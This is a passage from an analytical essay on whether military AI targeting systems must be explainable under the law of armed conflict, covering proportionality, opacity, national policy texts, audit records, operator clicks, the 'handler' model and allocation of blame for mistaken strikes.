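The rule of distinction allows her to attack only military objectives, and if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, she must treat them as one. Proportionality forbids the attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage she anticipates. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

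None of these rules mentions explanations. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, point out that the treaty uses words such as "expected" and "anticipated". The law therefore judges a decision by what the person could reasonably foresee, and an officer who makes an honest and reasonable mistake has not broken it. But she must consider all the information she should have, including how reliable her equipment is in the current conditions. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, described a similar test in Lyngaas's CNN article, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. He said that after a mistaken strike, investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any AI output.

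Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, thinks commanders need explanations to meet these duties. He argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information made it a target and how the software weighed that information. He compares this to police officers, who have to state their grounds for an arrest.

Whether he is right depends on what the software has determined and what else the officer can check. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, distinguish factual determinations, such as what type of vehicle an object is, from legal ones, such as whether it is a military objective. If a drone's camera shows the officer the launch rail, she can verify the label "launcher" without knowing anything about the network. But if software flags a man because of his phone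 calls, there may be no image that can confirm its judgment, and she has to examine the calls, which are both the system's reasons and her evidence. Without them, she can rely only on the system's past accuracy.

Reasons matter even more in judging proportionality. If the software returns only "strike acceptable", the officer doesn't know how many deaths the calculation allowed for or what value it assigned to destroying the launcher. Sullivan quotes Germany's position that military advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract. If the software instead returns "six people in the farmhouse, counted three hours ago", she can weigh the harm against the military advantage herself and ask for a newer count.

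The law requires a reasonable basis for judgement. An explanation can be part of that basis, and is sometimes essential to it, but data from a second sensor will often be better.

### Can opacity make a system unlawful?

Kwik and Van Engers argue that using a fully opaque system could itself violate the law, because opacity can prevent a state from fulfilling its legal duties. Before adopting a weapon, a state must establish that it can distinguish military from civilian targets, which is difficult if nobody can tell how it will respond to situations unlike the tests. Before an attack, a commander must predict how the weapon will behave in a particular town and against the enemy's likely countermeasures. After a violation, the state must find the cause, prevent a repetition and punish anyone at fault.

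This conclusion has limits. Kwik and Van Engers acknowledge that no rule expressly bans opaque AI and that the law does not require perfect accuracy. They also wrote mainly about physical weapons and set aside software that supports tactical decisions. Opaque AI is easier to use lawfully in decision support, because a wrong label harms nobody until a person acts on it.

They don't think a commander needs a detailed account of the algorithm during an attack either. The commander probably only needs to understand how different inputs affect the system's behaviour, and should learn this from earlier testing. The Patriot crews in 2003 lacked this kind of knowledge because developers had paid too little attention to the system's weaknesses.

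Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that predictability may be all a user needs, because soldiers who know when a weapon works and when it fails can use it lawfully without knowing why. Kwik and Van Engers would accept a similar standard during an attack. It is still disputed whether testing alone can make an opaque system predictable enough.

William Boothby, a retired legal officer of the Royal Air Force, warns in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a system may give the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. The MSTAR networks that partly relied on the grass are an example. But more varied testing can reveal this problem without explanations, and the low scores of Shaya's networks in unfamiliar scenes are a clearer warning to a commander than a heat map. Explanations can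 help testers decide what to vary, such as the ground. Since no test programme covers every situation, a commander also needs a list of untested conditions.

Boothby thinks commanders are entitled to assume that a system issued by their state is lawful to use within the limits in its documents. That assumption is fair to an officer who can't audit a neural network, but it seems to cover only her choice to use the system. If the documents allow the launcher-detection model over farmland, she may use it there, but she still has to verify the vehicle it flags by the barn.

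In *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), Kwik and Van Engers derive minimum levels of performance and explainability from the law. Among systems that meet both, they would prioritize performance. Suppose three models classify 96, 92 and 85 percent of vehicles correctly, and only the second and third are explainable enough. The state should choose the second, even if the third is easier to understand.

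This is a sensible guideline, but states have not agreed on either minimum. The performance figure should also measure how well the analyst and the model work together. Several of the reliance experiments found that explanations made people agree with a model more often without improving their judgement, so a model that meets both minimums could still lead to bad decisions.

### What current rules require

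In addition to the law, governments have adopted their own rules and commitments. The table lists the wording most relevant to what a person must understand or decide.

| Text | Operative words | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The Pentagon and its personnel |
| US defence AI principles (2020) | "appropriate levels of judgment" | The Pentagon and its personnel |
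| NATO's AI strategy (2021, revised 2024) | AI must "be appropriately understandable and transparent" | NATO members, as a political commitment |
| UK Joint Service Publication 936 | Analysts of the system must determine "the level of understanding they require", for each group that interacts with it | The UK Ministry of Defence |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and documentation; "exercise appropriate care" | Nobody legally; states that endorse it make a political commitment |
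| UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239 (2024) | International law applies "throughout all stages of the life cycle" of military AI | Nobody by itself, but the law it affirms already binds states |

Four of the six texts use "appropriate" or "appropriately", but the quoted wording includes no test for what is appropriate. An armed force that calls a 20-second review appropriate for a familiar target could therefore cite the same sentence as a critic who calls it reckless.

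Lyngaas reported in May 2026 that Directive 3000.09 was still in effect. The quoted requirement concerns autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets. Even so, a Pentagon official pointed to the directive when CNN asked about the latest legal guidance on using AI in war.

The British rule is the most useful for designing explanations, because it starts from the different needs of the people who interact with the system. But Sari and Evans found that the publication has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and only three on law. They add that companies have no duty under the law of armed conflict to make compliant products. A ministry could therefore pay for a system and only later discover that it can't lawfully use it.

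Sullivan sees a retreat from explainability in the other texts. NATO's revised strategy recommits members to the original principle but sets no goals for achieving it, and the Political Declaration doesn't mention explainability. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* gives the Declaration a more demanding reading, in which "appropriate care" means conscious decisions for each context, informed by the system's function, the user's training, the target, the environment and the law. Commanders could use a standard like this, but *Through a Glass, Darkly* points to a lack of clear guidelines on how well they must understand their systems.

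The UN resolution passed by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, so few states dispute that the law applies. They agree much less on what it means for an operator looking at a screen. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (June 2026) still urged states to acknowledge that military AI creates new problems of transparency and accountability.

People harmed by an attack have a different interest in explanations. In *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, the campaign group Article 36 notes that civilian rules have imposed duties to explain automated data processing, including to the people it harms, and argues for a similar legal requirement for autonomous weapons. None of the words in the table would entitle the farmer's family to learn why the software labelled his harvester a launcher.

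### What an audit record has to contain

Traceability, the ability to reconstruct a decision afterwards, doesn't depend on explanations. Complete logs make an opaque model's decisions traceable, even if nobody ever learns why it classified an object as a launcher rather than a harvester. A heat map offers the operator an explanation, but the decision can't be traced if the display saves nothing.

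The table lists what an investigator would need for the attack on the harvester, with invented entries.

| Item | Example entry | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Data and their age | Original radar image from 02:10; last camera image nine days old | Whether the evidence was current |
| Model version and settings | Launcher model 4.2; alerts above a score of 0.6 | How the same model responds to the same image |
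| Output | Launcher 0.87; harvester 0.09 | Whether the screen showed an alternative |
| Explanation shown | Copy of the heat map; open for 4 seconds from 02:50 | What the analyst could have seen |
| Human action | Analyst forwarded the label; officer approved at 02:58 | Who confirmed or changed what |
| Time taken and workload | 14 seconds; 63 items waiting | Whether a real check was possible |
| Later result | Photograph shows a harvester | How often such labels are wrong |

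The record also needs one identifier that follows the vehicle from the radar image to the officer's map. Otherwise the officer's file may contain only a symbol, with no link to the score or the heat map. A force should keep the same record for targets that people rejected, since nobody can calculate a rejection rate from approved targets alone.

Investigators need a language model's saved answer, the question it was given and any documents it retrieved, because the model may answer differently when they run it again.

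Storage cost is a weak reason for not keeping such records. If each of 5,000 items a day took up 50 megabytes, the archive would grow by about 91 terabytes a year. Long videos would need much more space, but a force could keep only the relevant parts.

After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed, so the military could learn from the error. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks warns that this kind of learning fails if an AI system nominates targets in a way nobody can trace. Boothby also compares human and machine errors, noting that people can usually identify and understand a human mistake.

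A partly opaque model can still be easier to investigate than a person if someone has saved the right version. Investigators can rerun it without the barn in the image and see whether the score changes, although this may not reveal everything the model used. They can't rerun an analyst's decision, and her memory may be wrong. Crew members on the Vincennes remembered a descending aircraft, but recordings contradicted them.

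Records can also affect what counts as a reasonable mistake next time. The Asser Institute's *‘Iterative assessment’* describes Kwik's framework for learning from how AI performs in operations. Some first failures may be unavoidable, but armed forces have a duty to prevent repeat harm once a risk is known and foreseeable. If the record shows that the launcher model mislabelled three harvesters in June, nobody can credibly claim that a fourth such error in July was unexpected.

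### What a click proves

If the record shows that the analyst opened the heat map and clicked "reviewed", it proves that the explanation appeared on her screen, but not that she understood it. The entry would be the same whether she noticed that the bright area was wet ground or was talking to a colleague instead.

The click is especially weak evidence if most people click anyway. Suppose half of the analysts understand a certain warning. Of those who understand it, 95 percent click, and so do 90 percent of those who don't. The chance that an analyst who clicked understood the warning is

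$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.90}\approx0.51$$

The click has raised the estimate from 50 to 51 percent. If the software requires a click to continue, the click doesn't change the estimate.

Logs are better at showing that an operator could not have understood an explanation than at showing that she did. If an explanation takes 30 seconds to read and was open for four seconds, she cannot have read all of it.

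A short written reason, such as "approved because the infrared image shows a raised launch rail", is stronger evidence of understanding. An investigator can compare it with the image. Spending one minute writing a reason for each of 5,000 items a day would occupy about 3.5 positions around the clock, but writing reasons for only the 300 final approvals would take five hours a day. People may start copying standard phrases, so the force should check some of the reasons against the images. Drills with planted errors can show whether staff generally understand the display, but not whether an analyst understood a particular heat map on a given night.

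### Handlers instead of users

In a 2024 article, Wood doubts that explanations are the right foundation for responsible use. He argues that they mainly help engineers who design a system or investigate its faults. Soldiers, he says, have little time to read them, and a short explanation will leave out many subtle factors. He also worries that explanations could become a "check box", with a force giving a system to poorly trained people because it appears explainable.

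As an alternative, *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes treating people as handlers, like soldiers who work with dogs. Handlers cannot see into a dog's mind, but they learn from long experience when it is likely to misbehave, and they are responsible for deciding when to let it off the leash. A handler of an AI system would take part in its training, study its mistakes, try to trick it, and help technicians after a failure. During an operation, she would have to stop an attack if she judged the system unsafe to use.

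This proposal rightly names a responsible person before anything goes wrong and gives her practice with the system's errors, which an explanation can't replace. The work with pathologists and cadets also gives some support to the idea that skilled people are less likely to follow bad advice, though the experiments didn't include handlers.

The best objection is that a targeting analyst gets much poorer feedback than a dog handler, who sees at once if the dog has brought back the wrong object. An analyst may never learn whether the vehicle she forwarded was a launcher. Her instincts would then come mostly from training, which can also mislead her. A handler who had worked with an MSTAR network only on its familiar grass field would have seen it succeed about 99 times in 100 and learned a confidence that was misplaced elsewhere. Wood answers that handlers should experience many environments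 and be suspicious of new ones. This is good advice, but it makes his proposal depend on the broad testing that he and his critics already want.

Analysts may need retraining each time the software is updated. If the vendor updates the model every 13 weeks and each analyst needs two weeks with the new version, retraining takes about 15 percent of their working time. The force could update less often, but known faults would then stay in the model for longer.

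Wood himself discusses other limits of the comparison. A frightened dog makes one mistake in one place, while a fault in networked software can spread to many platforms. People can also become too attached to machines, and he mentions a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

Handlers and explanations are compatible. Wood accepts that explanations could help someone who already knows a system well, but warns that they might also dull that person's instincts. He calls for experiments with real teams to find out. Until someone runs them, the handler approach is a plausible way to organise training, but there is no direct evidence that it reduces wrong approvals.

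### Who gets the blame

Explanations could also make accountability less fair. If the screen showed "harvester 0.09" and the analyst clicked past it, the vendor and the commander can say she was warned. A vendor that wants to avoid blame has a reason to add warnings to every alert, even though nobody could read them all.

Kwik and Van Engers point out that courts rarely punish people for results they could not foresee, and that an explanation makes a failure easier to foresee. An explanation therefore also makes it easier to blame a user who went ahead. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with "the human operator and the chain of command". The official named the operator first, and the operator's clicks are also the easiest to log.

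The strongest reply is that opaque systems would protect everyone from blame, including people who deserve it. Kwik and Van Engers warn that users and designers can escape blame because opacity keeps them ignorant. A good record can also shift blame up the chain of command, because it shows what each person knew and how much time they had.

| What the record shows about the harvester | Who had the best chance to prevent the mistake |
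|---|---|
| A specific warning, a second image and ten minutes to decide | The analyst |
| A warning on every alert and 20 seconds for each | The commander who set the pace, and the display's designers |
| Testers knew of the fault, but the unit never received their report | The officials who issued the system |
| The vendor hid a failed test | The vendor |

Even when it is clear who could have prevented a mistake, a court may not convict anyone. Under one standard at the International Criminal Court, the accused must have known that the violation "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An officer who knew that three in ten launcher labels were wrong knew of a serious risk, but that knowledge would probably not meet the standard for a single attack. A machine can't stand trial in her place, and Kwik and Van Engers report wide opposition to punishing military users without proof of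 fault. Most honest mistakes will therefore lead to no more than discipline, new instructions or a claim against the state.

The reply to the worry about blame also assumes that the record reaches someone who is free to use it against a commander. If the commander controls the logs, investigators may learn that the analyst spent four seconds on the heat map but not that 63 items were waiting. An armed force could reduce this risk by having an inspector outside the chain of command keep a copy. It could also require investigators to assume that nobody made a check if the required record is missing. Without this rule, a unit that keeps poor records could more easily claim that nobody could have foreseen the mistake.
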